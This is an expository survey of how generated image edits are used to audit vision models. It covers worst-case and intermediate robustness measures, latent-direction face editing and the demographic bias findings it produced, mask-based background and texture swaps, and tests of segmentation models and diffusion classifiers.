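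The search may also exploit a rare combination of changes that are harmless on their own. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests for such combinations in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It edits the image alone, the question alone, and then both. It attributes a failure to the combination only if the model handles each edit correctly by itself. It also passes the unedited images through the generator, as in a null edit.

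Often the effects of the two edits add up. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1.0 on the model's internal score, and each edit reduces the lead by 0.6. Either edit alone leaves the correct answer ahead by 0.4, but together they put the wrong answer ahead by 0.2. Of the combined failures for which Duan and colleagues had scores, only 16.5% went beyond this kind of addition and would therefore be unexpected from tests of single attributes.

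An apparent failure may also be a correct response to an edit that changed the right answer. Duan and colleagues had another model check for this, and it confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures. People agreed with between 88.8% and 94.6% of the failures it confirmed.

Some attacks use the same generators as audits. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, searched over the attributes of generated faces for natural-looking images that fool a classifier. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, edited attributes to push face-recognition systems towards a chosen wrong answer. Both groups chose edits for their effect on the model, whereas an auditor would fix the edits beforehand and report the effect of all of them. The attacks' success rates therefore show that harmful edits exist, but don't measure how much a typical change of hair colour matters.

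### Measures between the mean and the maximum

A simple compromise is to draw k random edits for each image and keep the most harmful one. If the model fails on a share p of all edits to an image, the chance that at least one of k independent draws causes a failure is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1%, that is about 10% with ten draws and 63% with a hundred, so a worst-of-k result can't be interpreted unless k is stated. In the two-model example, if backgrounds are drawn without repeats, Model A's error rises from 6% for one background to 30% for five and 60% for ten, while Model B's stays at 6%.

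On the rotated and shifted photographs, the classifier's accuracy under the worst of ten random transformations was 47.8%, about halfway between its accuracy on random transformations and on the full grid. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training pictures raised accuracy on random transformations from 63.4% to 68.6%, but accuracy on the full grid only from 31.4% to 32.9%. When Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten, grid accuracy rose to 52.8%. A developer who tracked only average accuracy would have missed most of the difference between the two training methods.

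Rice and colleagues propose a continuous scale. For each image, they raise every loss to a power q, take the mean, and then take the q-th root:

intermediate loss = ( mean of loss^q over edits drawn from P )^(1/q)

With q = 1, this is the ordinary average. As q grows, larger losses get more weight, and in the limit only the largest counts. With ten equally likely backgrounds, Model A scores 6% at q = 1, 19% at q = 2, 48% at q = 10 and 60% in the limit. Model B scores 6% throughout, because each of its images fails on either all ten backgrounds or none.

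The choice of q can reverse a comparison. Rice and colleagues tested networks on small photographs with slight pixel noise, using a loss that has no upper limit:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Against attacks | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The ordinary network is better on average but worse from q = 10 onwards. High values of q are hard to estimate because random samples rarely include the most harmful noise. At q = 1,000, plain random sampling estimated the ordinary network's loss at 1.22, compared with 4.99 when the sampling was gradually shifted towards noise with a high loss.

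It is also hard to explain what q = 100 means. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) objects that q has no clear relationship to how robust the resulting classifier is, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the objection.

A tolerance is easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report the share of images for which the classifier stays correct under at least a given percentage of the changes, such as 95%. At 95%, Model A passes on 40 of the 100 images and Model B on 94. At 90%, Model A passes on all 100 and Model B still on 94. The ranking can reverse here too, but the people who will use the classifier can discuss whether one failure in ten is acceptable.

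Another option is to find a hard set of edits once and then use it for every classifier. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, did this with eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. A pairing assigns each kind of object its own kind of background, such as the sea for trucks, so there are 40,320 possible pairings. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to choose the hardest pairing and tested it on other classifiers. If each classifier were tested on its own hardest pairing, the scores would not be comparable.

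Li first excluded classifiers whose accuracy changed noticeably when the objects were pasted back onto their own backgrounds. On new photographs, the remaining 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest pairing. The test needed new photographs because the hardest of 40,320 pairings is bound to look harder than it really is on the photographs used to choose it. The drop on those photographs was slightly larger, at 7.4 points, but after allowing for this bias, Li no longer considered it firm enough to show that the difficulty carries over to other classifiers.

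No two classifiers clearly swapped ranks on the hardest pairing, unlike in the pixel-noise results of Rice and colleagues. Li's test is much milder than an attack because it applies one rule to every image of a kind and doesn't optimise images individually.

### Who chose the edits

Average sensitivity depends on the distribution researchers choose to draw the changes from. At the largest noise level Zhang and colleagues tested, the ordinary network kept 47% of its correct answers under uniform noise and about 30% under two other common kinds. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk for cases where the distribution is unknown.

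The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy when backgrounds are generated. In tests by Malik and colleagues, the seven classifiers averaged 94.7% accuracy when the prompt contained only the object's name, 83.4% when it asked for a coloured background and 81.6% when it asked for a textured one. The colour and texture figures come from the worst of several prompts, so they partly measure the worst case. For a group of CLIP models, accuracy rose from 77.4% on the original photographs to 81.6% with the prompt that contained only the object's name. Malik and colleagues suggest this may be because the diffusion model uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts.

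A worst-case figure is open to the same objection, because somebody also chose the set of edits. Adding edits to the set can raise the maximum loss but never lower it, so an auditor who wants an alarming figure can keep adding them.

The usual reply is to report results per attribute, or better, per value of the attribute, so that readers can apply their own weights. In Li's results, buildings reduced accuracy on aeroplanes by 51 points compared with a plain grey background, while clouds reduced it by only 4. The average loss is 30 points if all eight backgrounds are weighted equally, but about 5 for a camera that sees aeroplanes only against clear sky and clouds, in equal proportions.

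Reweighting works only for tested backgrounds, and a table of single attributes leaves out combinations such as those in *VLTest*. A long table also brings back the selection problem. With 64 combinations of object and background, the largest measured effect is probably somewhat exaggerated, so an auditor who wants to single it out should measure it again on new photographs.

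## Editing faces along directions in a generator's latent space

To edit an attribute such as age or a beard, an auditor must first find which combination of numbers in a GAN's latent code changes it, because no single number does. In 2019, Denton and colleagues did this by fitting a linear classifier to the codes and moving across its boundary. In 2023, Liang and colleagues described this as the most common strategy.

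### Finding the direction for an attribute

Denton and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as "Young", "Heavy_Makeup" and "Smiling". Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a GAN on the photographs. Theirs turns 128 random numbers into a face of 128 by 128 pixels.
2. Train an encoder, which works in the opposite direction. The researchers generated faces from known codes and trained the encoder to recover the code from the face. It can then estimate a code for any CelebA photograph, so the labels on the photographs become labels on codes.
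3. For each attribute, take 800 codes of faces that have it and 800 of faces that don't, and fit a linear classifier that separates them. This classifier multiplies each of the 128 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the attribute if the total is high enough. The boundary between the two answers is flat. The weights, read as the coordinates of an arrow, point straight across it, along what mathematicians call the normal. Scaled to length 1, this arrow is the latent direction d.
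4. Draw a new random code z, generate faces from z + λd for values of λ between −1 and 1, and record the smile classifier's score for each. Positive values add the attribute and negative values remove it. The main result for each attribute is the signed mean change in the score.

Smiling is correlated with several other attributes in CelebA, so a direction fitted to an unbalanced sample could partly encode smiling. The researchers therefore chose the 1,600 codes so that smiling was equally common among the faces with and without each attribute. They also balanced the label "Male", because many attributes are correlated with it.

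The smile classifier was right on 89.3% of real photographs. Its score changed when the researchers moved generated faces along the directions for youth, heavy make-up, blond hair and stubble, although the mouths looked nearly identical to them. The change was roughly proportional to the size of the step, and was larger for faces whose score started between 0.3 and 0.7. To check for erratic behaviour, the researchers also generated faces from codes between those of two smiling faces. The classifier labelled 98% of these faces as smiling.

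Adding make-up often changed the hairstyle or hair colour too, and sometimes removed a beard. A shift in the smile score could therefore be due to the change in hair. On real photographs, the classifier wrongly labelled 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up as smiling, compared with 12.3% of those without, but the two groups differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't show that make-up itself caused the errors. The researchers judged the edits by eye and left a study with human raters for later.

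The researchers refused to edit the attribute "Male". CelebA labels gender as if it were binary and visible to anyone, and its celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression. Moving along the "Male" direction would have changed several stereotyped features at once, and the researchers thought publishing the results would reinforce the idea that men and women should look a certain way. They recommend editing only observable characteristics.

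In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) edited both gender and race. They objected that Denton's GAN had learned without attribute labels, which left the attributes entangled in its codes. Their encoder learns to produce a code from which another network can't predict gender, and their decoder receives gender as a separate number. They also held apparent age and smiling fixed, and pasted only the facial skin back into the photograph so the hair and background stayed the same.

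In one study, researchers edited the apparent gender and race of people in pictures of 129 occupations and sent the results to image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. Making a face more feminine or masculine shifted occupational labels, such as those for nurses and scientists, largely in line with the actual gender gap in those jobs. The services responded less to race than to gender, but that comparison is shaky because a step on the race scale may not change a face as visibly as a step on the gender scale.

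### Keeping directions apart

Balakrishnan and colleagues also used latent directions, but obtained and applied them differently. They generated 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces much more realistic portraits, and paid people to rate each one for gender, skin colour, age, hair length and other attributes. They used human ratings because labels from an existing classifier, though cheaper, could have carried its biases into the directions. If the classifier confused short hair with masculinity, for example, the hair direction would too, and the audit would be using one biased classifier to measure another.

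Directions found using human labels are not necessarily independent, because the attributes may still occur together in the generated faces. Suppose a code had only two numbers, with (1, 0) as the direction for femininity and (0.6, 0.8) as the direction for hair length. A step of length 1 along the hair direction would raise the linear model's estimate of hair length by 1, but it would also raise the estimate of femininity by 0.6.

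Orthogonalisation removes the overlap by subtracting from the hair direction the part that lies along the femininity direction. This leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after scaling to length 1. A step in this new direction doesn't change the estimate of femininity. A step of length 1 raises the estimate of hair length by only 0.8, so the step has to be 1.25 long to have the original effect on hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues corrected each direction for all the other attributes at once. Before the correction, shortening the hair made faces look more masculine, but afterwards, in the examples they show, it no longer did. The skin colour direction hardly changed.

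The correction guarantees only that the linear estimates stay constant, so a picture can still change in ways they miss. Lengthening a man's hair still often added a beard, even though facial hair was a labelled attribute. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had labelled.

Newer generators still have this problem. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a diffusion method trained on CelebA. When the method edits a face to make it male, it removes the make-up and keeps long hair, because CelebA contains men with long hair.

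### Grids of matched faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues call their sets of faces transects. To make one, they take a random code and shift it until the estimates for skin tone, hair length and gender are all neutral. They then move the code in both directions along each attribute, which gives eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female. They made 1,000 transects, or 8,000 images.

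The researchers had five people rate each attribute of each image and used their perceptions as the ground truth, because the generator's settings can differ from what people see. In one grid, the generator had been set to draw a woman, but the raters saw a man. If the setting had counted as the truth, a classifier that agreed with the raters would have been marked wrong. Including those for the 5,000 faces used to find the directions, the 520,000 ratings took about ten hours and cost about $6,200, at 1.2 cents each.

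They then discarded faces that looked fake or whose gender, skin tone or hair length was ambiguous, which left 5,713 images. On average, they kept fewer than six of the eight faces in each grid. The analysis therefore compares groups of similar faces more than complete matched sets, and must account for the remaining differences in another way.

For this, the researchers used regression. In its simplest form, the model is:

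error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise

Each x is 1 if a face has a certain attribute, such as dark skin or a beard, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much more often the classifier errs when the first attribute is present and the others stay the same. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the researchers used logistic regression with 17 such variables, and its coefficients describe changes in the log-odds of an error.

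The estimate is causal only if the attributes' effects are roughly additive, no relevant attribute is missing, and none of the included attributes is a consequence of the one under study. The effects of age and gender clearly weren't additive for children and teenagers, so the researchers excluded these age groups, reducing the sample to 5,335. The earrings are an example of a missing attribute.

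### What the matched faces changed

The portraits of parliamentarians come from Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018). According to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), that study found that commercial gender classifiers misclassified up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women but only 0.8% of light-skinned men.

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained one of their two classifiers on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a more racially balanced dataset. On the portraits, both classifiers did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the matched faces, both made more errors on women with shorter hair, and changing the skin tone had no consistent effect. In the regression, gender, hair length, age, facial hair and make-up had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible.

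The results on the matched faces suggest adding photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of every race to the training set, as well as more children and teenagers. An engineer who saw only the portrait results might instead add photographs of dark-skinned women.

This result may not hold for the commercial systems that Buolamwini and Gebru tested, because Balakrishnan and colleagues examined only their own models. They chose these because other researchers can retrain them, while a company may change its service at any time. Similar errors on the portraits are consistent with a similar cause but don't prove one. Balakrishnan and all three colleagues were affiliated with Amazon's cloud division, which sells face analysis.

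The earrings are a more specific worry because they appeared on the generated dark-skinned women. If a classifier treats earrings as a sign of a woman, it will classify these faces more accurately than it would without the earrings, which could hide a real effect of skin tone. The beards may similarly explain why longer hair didn't increase the errors on men.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM tested the company's commercial gender classifier in August 2018 on their own version of the parliamentary portraits (*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, 2018). The classifier was right on 82.5% of dark-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. The researchers changed skin tone without a generator, by making the skin pixels lighter or darker while keeping their hue, so hair and earrings could not change.

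Researchers lightened the skin of 212 dark-skinned women in photos. The classifier's score changed by no more than 0.1 for 87% of the women with a simple shift in brightness, and for 77% with a slower method that gave more realistic pictures. The researchers concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. However, the classifier had originally misclassified fewer than 40 of these women. The simple method corrected five of those errors and the realistic one corrected nine, or roughly a quarter. Skin tone was probably not the main cause of the errors, but its effect seems more than minimal.

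Muthukumar and colleagues also sorted the women in the unedited portraits by hair length:

| | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 75% | 92% | 72% |
| Light-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% | 46% |

Hair length matters here as well, but it can't explain the whole gap. Weighted by hair length, these figures put dark-skinned women about 15 points behind. If they had short hair as rarely as the light-skinned women, they would still be about 11 points behind. (Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost no light-skinned women with short hair in their replica, so the two groups must have drawn the line between short and long in different places.)

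When Muthukumar and colleagues trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair, the gap persisted. One version correctly classified 66% of dark-skinned women and 81% of light-skinned women. This shows that features of the face alone can produce the disparity. It doesn't show that the IBM service ignored hair, since a classifier trained without hair has to use something else. The researchers suspect the lips, eyes and cheeks, including make-up, based on a method that searches for the smallest part of a picture sufficient for the same classification. Like a heat map, this method shows which part of the picture matters, but not which property of that part.

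The dark-skinned parliamentarians were mostly of African descent, and a classifier trained mainly on European faces could fail on their facial features whatever their skin tone. If so, editing skin tone alone will miss the problem, because the women would be misclassified just as often after the edit.

It is also unclear how long a result about a commercial system stays valid. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the companies named in *Gender Shades* updated their systems after its publication and substantially reduced the gaps, so the service that Muthukumar and colleagues tested may already have differed from the one studied in *Gender Shades*.

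*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) confirms that gender classifiers err more often on women and that the size of the problem depends heavily on appearance. It tested openly available classifiers on faces made by a text-guided generator. One of them, DeepFace, recognised 64.0% of the women as women when the prompt asked for an intelligent person, but only 18.5% when it asked for an unintelligent one. A classifier trained on FairFace recognised at least 88.7%, even with negative prompts. Because a prompt like this can alter the whole face, the experiment doesn't identify which feature caused the errors.

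### From classifying faces to recognising them

Face recognition systems compare two pictures and decide whether they show the same person. They can wrongly reject two pictures of one person (a false non-match) or wrongly accept pictures of two different people (a false match). Liang and colleagues extended the matched-face method to this task. Extending the method this way requires generated faces that look like the same person in different conditions.

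The researchers started from 1,000 random faces, kept 300 that a human judge found convincing and chose 100 of these that differed clearly in shape. They turned each face into six people, a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (White, Black and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of these 600 people, which gave 10,200 images. They formed 12,000 pairs of images meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people.

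The directions for race and gender came from 100,000 faces that an existing classifier had labelled, a shortcut that Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided. People then checked the results, producing 555,000 annotations. Nine people judged each pair of images. To decide whether a pair showed the same person, the researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five.

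All three research models tested made the fewest errors on White faces. When the pose varied, one did markedly worse on Black women, and when age varied, all three did worst on Black men. Poorly generated images of Black and East Asian people could have produced the same pattern, but annotators' judgments of identity were about equally consistent in every group, which counts against that explanation.

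The result is consistent with the finding that skin tone has a negligible effect on gender classification, because the task is different and the edit changes apparent race, which includes the shape of the face.

Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2024) replaced most of the human checking with automatic filters when they built *CounterFace*, a dataset whose current version they presented in June 2026. They used a GAN editor and a diffusion editor to make 144,000 candidate pairs for 20 attributes and eight demographic groups. The filters rejected a pair if it had visible distortions, if the intended attribute hadn't changed or if another attribute had. This left 11,821 pairs, usually 75 for each combination of attribute and group.

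They tested two commercial systems, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++, along with four open ones. At a threshold that accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people, these are some of Rekognition's false non-match rates:

| Edit | East Asian men | East Asian women | Black men | Black women | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick beard | 24.0% | 55.8% | 0% | 28.0% | 2.7% | 40.0% |
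| Sunglasses | 24.0% | 29.3% | 0% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Face mask | 13.3% | 18.7% | 0% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 14.7% |
| Shoulder-length hair | 28.0% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rekognition had no false non-matches after any edit to skin tone, and the other five systems had relatively few. These results, which include commercial systems, agree with the earlier ones on gender classification. However, zero failures in 75 pairs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%. The filter that checked skin tone also matched people's judgments only 46.7% of the time for East Asian women. Differences between columns are less certain than differences within them, because each group consists of different invented people. Liang and colleagues, in contrast, derived all six groups from the same starting faces.

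The filters affected the results considerably. When Ramesh and colleagues also included pairs in which other attributes had changed, false non-match rates rose for most combinations, especially for facial hair and for objects covering the face. Even the filtered set contains errors. In a survey of part of the dataset, a majority of raters agreed with the automatic attribute checks for only 62.6% of the accepted pairs. The paper's higher figure of 84% counts pairs for which at least one rater agreed.

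Studies of real photographs also point to hair and make-up. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) selected photographs so that the visible face filled an equal share of the picture for women and men. This brought women's false non-match rate close to men's, and sometimes below it. In one collection where a gap remained, also balancing make-up narrowed it further.

The approach also works for other kinds of model. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) used generated faces with controlled attributes to test five fake-face detectors, and found significant differences for several attributes. The detectors' biases on the same images were mostly unrelated. If flaws in the generated faces had caused the differences, the biases would probably have been more alike.

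Matched faces can also reveal a disparity that is not evident in ordinary photographs. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used 18,000 faces from Liang and colleagues' collection to measure how strongly CLIP associates a face with descriptions such as "friendly". Among the six groups, CLIP associated Black women least with competence when they frowned and most when they smiled broadly. Their scores also changed with age in an unusual way, a pattern not evident in two large collections of real photographs.

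This is probably because those collections don't control for expression, lighting or pose. On the matched faces, smiling changed CLIP's associations more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. But the largest differences were between individual faces in the same demographic group. Hausladen and colleagues also found small differences in brightness between the six groups of generated faces, which they have not ruled out as a confounder.

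## Changing the background, colour or texture with a mask

A step along a latent direction redraws the whole picture, which is how beards and earrings appear on faces that nobody meant to alter in that way. With photographs of animals and objects, auditors can avoid this by deciding beforehand which pixels may change. They use a mask, a second image of the same size with the value 1 wherever the object is and 0 everywhere else. If M is the mask, a change of background is

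edited image = M × original + (1 − M) × new background

The cow's pixels then come from the original photograph, and the pixels around it come from another source. Swapping M and 1 − M keeps the background and changes the object, for instance its colour or material. An auditor can also damage the object or the background instead of replacing it. Moayeri (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, added random noise to only one of the two. On average, models were more sensitive to noise on the object, but for some photographs, highly accurate models were much more sensitive to noise in the background.

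The formula keeps the cow itself the same in both pictures but doesn't ensure that it fits the new background. A mask that is slightly too wide copies a rim of grass onto the beach, and one that is too narrow cuts off the cow's ears. The cow may also be lit from a different direction than the scene, cast no shadow, or be as tall as the palm trees. A classifier may respond to any of these flaws, and the auditor would then mistake the response for an effect of the beach.

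The shape of a mask can give clues about the object it hides. Xiao and colleagues made background-only pictures by covering the rectangle around each object. A classifier trained only on cut-out objects against black still classified about 23% of these pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. The rectangle apparently revealed the object's size, which is a clue to its category.

### Separating the background's information from the effects of pasting

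The same-category backgrounds in Xiao and colleagues' background swaps control for such flaws. A cut-out insect has rough edges and traces of its old background wherever it is pasted, but only a background from another insect image helps identify it as an insect. The difference in accuracy between same-category and other backgrounds therefore measures how much the classifier uses the background's information about the category.

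The control matters a great deal when comparing these two classifiers, which have the same network design:

| Training pictures | Original photographs | Background from same category | Background from random category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine broad categories only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |

Replacing the original backgrounds with random ones lowers the two classifiers' accuracy by almost the same amount, 20.7 and 19.9 points. The loss of the background's information accounts for 14.3 points of the first classifier's drop and only 6.0 of the second's. The rest comes from cutting and pasting, which also removes the fit between an object and its original surroundings. Without the same-category set, an auditor would have concluded that the two classifiers rely on backgrounds about equally.

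Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet helps. Training on finer categories reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and using more pictures made no noticeable difference. Training on objects with random backgrounds nearly closed the gap but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

A random background can be almost right for an object or completely absurd. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested the range between these extremes. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with a generator and checked the results by eye. For each background, they ranked the ImageNet classes by their distance from the removed object's class, treating two classes as close if ten existing classifiers represent them similarly. They then pasted new objects onto 260 of the backgrounds, producing about 950,000 pictures.

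Accuracy fell steadily with distance for all 35 models tested, including a CLIP model. On average, it was 14.5 points lower for the farthest 25 ranks than for the nearest 25. Object size, position and outline hardly varied with distance, so they can't explain much of this drop. When Bersch and colleagues also allowed for some backgrounds and cut-outs being harder than others, the drop shrank to 9.9 points. In a separate sample, accounting for sudden changes in colour and brightness at the object's edge made almost no further difference.

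The steady decline in accuracy depends on how distance is measured. It also appeared with distances based on several independently trained vision models, but not with distances from a dictionary-like hierarchy of words or from CLIP's text encoder. On a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene.

### Blending the object into the new picture

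Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, used a diffusion model to avoid the visible seams of pasted pictures. At each denoising step, they put an equally noisy copy of the original animal back inside the mask, so the model generates a background that suits it. An extra term steers the background towards more or less detailed texture, which they measure by the total strength of the picture's spatial frequencies.

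To change an animal's size, position or direction, the researchers first erase it and fill the gap, then shrink, move or rotate the cut-out and blend it back in. They applied 11 edits to each of 4,352 animal photographs, which produced 47,872 test pictures.

Making the background more complex reduced accuracy by an average of 9.23 percentage points across the models tested. The drops below, in percentage points, are for three versions of one network, ResNet-50, and for a CLIP model that had not been trained further on ImageNet:

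| Edit | Ordinary training | Trained on painting-like pictures | Trained against attacks | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (null edit) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 11.6 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 12.2 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Background optimised to cause errors | 29.9 | 33.2 | 37.9 | 36.1 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the picture | 21.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 25.3 |
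| Animal shrunk to 5% and moved | 26.5 | 29.2 | 32.5 | 28.9 |

The null edit accounts for a small part of the ordinary network's drop on complex backgrounds, but almost a third of CLIP's. Comparing the two drops without subtracting the null edit's share would exaggerate CLIP's sensitivity to complexity. Simpler backgrounds also reduced accuracy, although Li and colleagues had assumed they would make the animal easier to see, so clutter hiding the animal can't fully explain the results. The last row combines the effects of shrinking and moving, because the researchers moved only animals they had already shrunk. For the ordinary network, the move itself added about 5 points.

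Li and colleagues also tested seven versions of ResNet-50 trained with methods meant to make it more robust. The ordinary version lost 15.7 points on average across ten edits. Three of the seven did worse: the one trained against attacks lost 19.0, the one trained on painting-like pictures lost 17.0, and one trained with added noise lost 16.2. The other four did better, and the best lost 11.8.

The average includes the background optimised to cause errors, which is suited to an attack rather than an audit. Without it, the noise-trained network and the ordinary one are equal at 14.1 points, and the other two are still worse.

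The network trained on painting-like pictures had learned to rely less on texture, which helped with leopard-print backgrounds but not with checkerboard ones. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with leopard print, this network lost 28.8 points and the ordinary network lost 35.5. With a checkerboard, it lost 40.4 points and the ordinary network lost 27.6.

### Texture against shape

That training method comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They wanted to know whether such convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur. Removing the texture by reducing photographs to silhouettes or line drawings lowered the networks' accuracy much more than people's. But the networks had not been trained on line drawings, so they may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar.

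The researchers therefore put the two cues in conflict. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the local patterns of another, to produce 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted these into 16 categories. The main measure is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. If a network names the shape's category for 10 pictures, the texture's for 30 and something else for 60, its shape share is 25%.

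People's shape share was 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Three other networks scored between 17% and 43%. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs redrawn in the style of random paintings, which makes texture useless for identifying the object. This network's shape share was 81%, so the preference for texture isn't a fixed property of the network's design.

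Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to how the test was built. The "texture" often includes colours and pieces of outline from the second picture. It covers both the object and the background, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. More fundamentally, a network that prefers texture when shape and texture conflict may not need texture when they agree.

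Burgert and colleagues instead suppress one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces to destroy an object's overall shape. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter removes fine texture while keeping strong edges. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy without overall shape and 80% without texture, but only 28% without local shape. People kept 76% without local shape, and a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe kept 62%. The researchers conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

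However, the edits were not equally strong. In the researchers' measurements on 800 photographs, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the test left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have hurt the network more, but the result would have been harder to interpret because such a filter also removes shape. The strongest one they measured left 19% of the texture and only 36% of the shape. Shuffling also creates straight seams that ordinary photographs don't contain.

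The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues compared texture with *overall* shape, and they counted a picture packed with bottles as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count each bottle's outline as local shape. Both sets of results indicate that overall shape matters fairly little to an ordinary ResNet-50. Neither edit cleanly separates small outlines from surface pattern, so it remains unclear how much of the model's performance depends on each.

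The choice between conflict and suppression depends on what the auditor needs to know. Suppression is better for predicting whether a classifier will still work when a camera blurs fine detail, while conflict is better for predicting how it will label a familiar object with a misleading surface, such as a car painted with leopard spots. The features a model relies on may also vary by field. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

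### Models that label every pixel

A segmentation model labels each pixel, for example as "horse" or "grass". Masks work particularly well for testing these models because people have already outlined the objects in the test photographs. But the edit must preserve those outlines exactly, or the original labels will no longer be correct.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, change an object's colour or material with a text-guided diffusion model. At each step, they restore everything outside the mask from the original. They also change the weather or style of whole pictures, without a mask. The score for each class is the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap, divided by the area that either one covers. These are averages over 13 models and all classes, on edited versions of two standard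 collections:

| Edit | Pascal | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| None (null edit) | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| Colour of the object | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| Material of the object | 60.0 | 39.2 |
| Weather | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| Style | 76.2 | 35.6 |

The researchers conclude that models are most vulnerable to changes of material, and suggest that this is because material affects texture. Changing the material did cause by far the largest drop on Pascal, 23 points, but weather and style did more damage on COCO. Since the ranking of attributes changes with the dataset, the Pascal result doesn't establish that models are generally vulnerable to changes of texture.

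Yin and colleagues also filter out faulty pixels, and this filtering may hide some real failures. They run a reference segmentation model on each edited picture and ignore any pixel where the model's error is more than twice, or less than half, the usual level for that class. This removes areas the generator got wrong, but also areas it generated correctly and the reference model segmented badly, so they set the limits loosely.

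Models that accept any written label and were trained on much larger collections kept more of their scores after changes of appearance than older models did. They had no advantage when the researchers shrank or moved the objects. The usual ways of varying training pictures didn't protect against changes of material. One of them, AugMix, raised a model's score on the null-edit pictures from 87.5 to 91.6, but lowered its score on pictures with edited materials from 61.5 to 56.8.

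### Backgrounds, diffusion classifiers and CLIP

A diffusion model can itself serve as a classifier. The user adds noise to a photograph and has the model predict that noise once for each possible label, such as "a cow" or "a camel". The label that gives the smallest prediction error wins. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared a classifier of this kind, built on Stable Diffusion 2, with OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder. They tested both on 525 photographs from 20 classes, with backgrounds from the collection that Malik and colleagues had made:

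| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Generated from the object's name | 96.95% | 99.62% |
| Changed in colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Changed in texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |
| Removed | 81.30% | 97.14% |

The diffusion classifier lost 14.7 points when the colour changed and 19.1 when the texture changed, while OpenCLIP lost 5.5 and 7.4. In relative terms, though, OpenCLIP looks less robust, because its error rate on changed textures was four times its original rate, compared with about three times for the diffusion classifier.

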